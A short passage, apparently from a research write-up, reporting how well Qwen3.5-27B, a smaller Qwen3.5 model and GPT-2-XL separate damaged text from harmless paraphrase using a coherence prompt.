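The model also has to be capable enough. With the coherence prompt, Qwen3.5-27B distinguished 38 of 40 damage conditions from harmless paraphrase, compared with 29 using the last token of the bare text. With the same prompt, GPT-2-XL distinguished only two, and in 27 conditions it responded more strongly to the paraphrase than to the damage. Size alone doesn't explain this, because the smallest Qwen3.5 model distinguished 20 conditions with about half as many parameters as GPT-2-XL.
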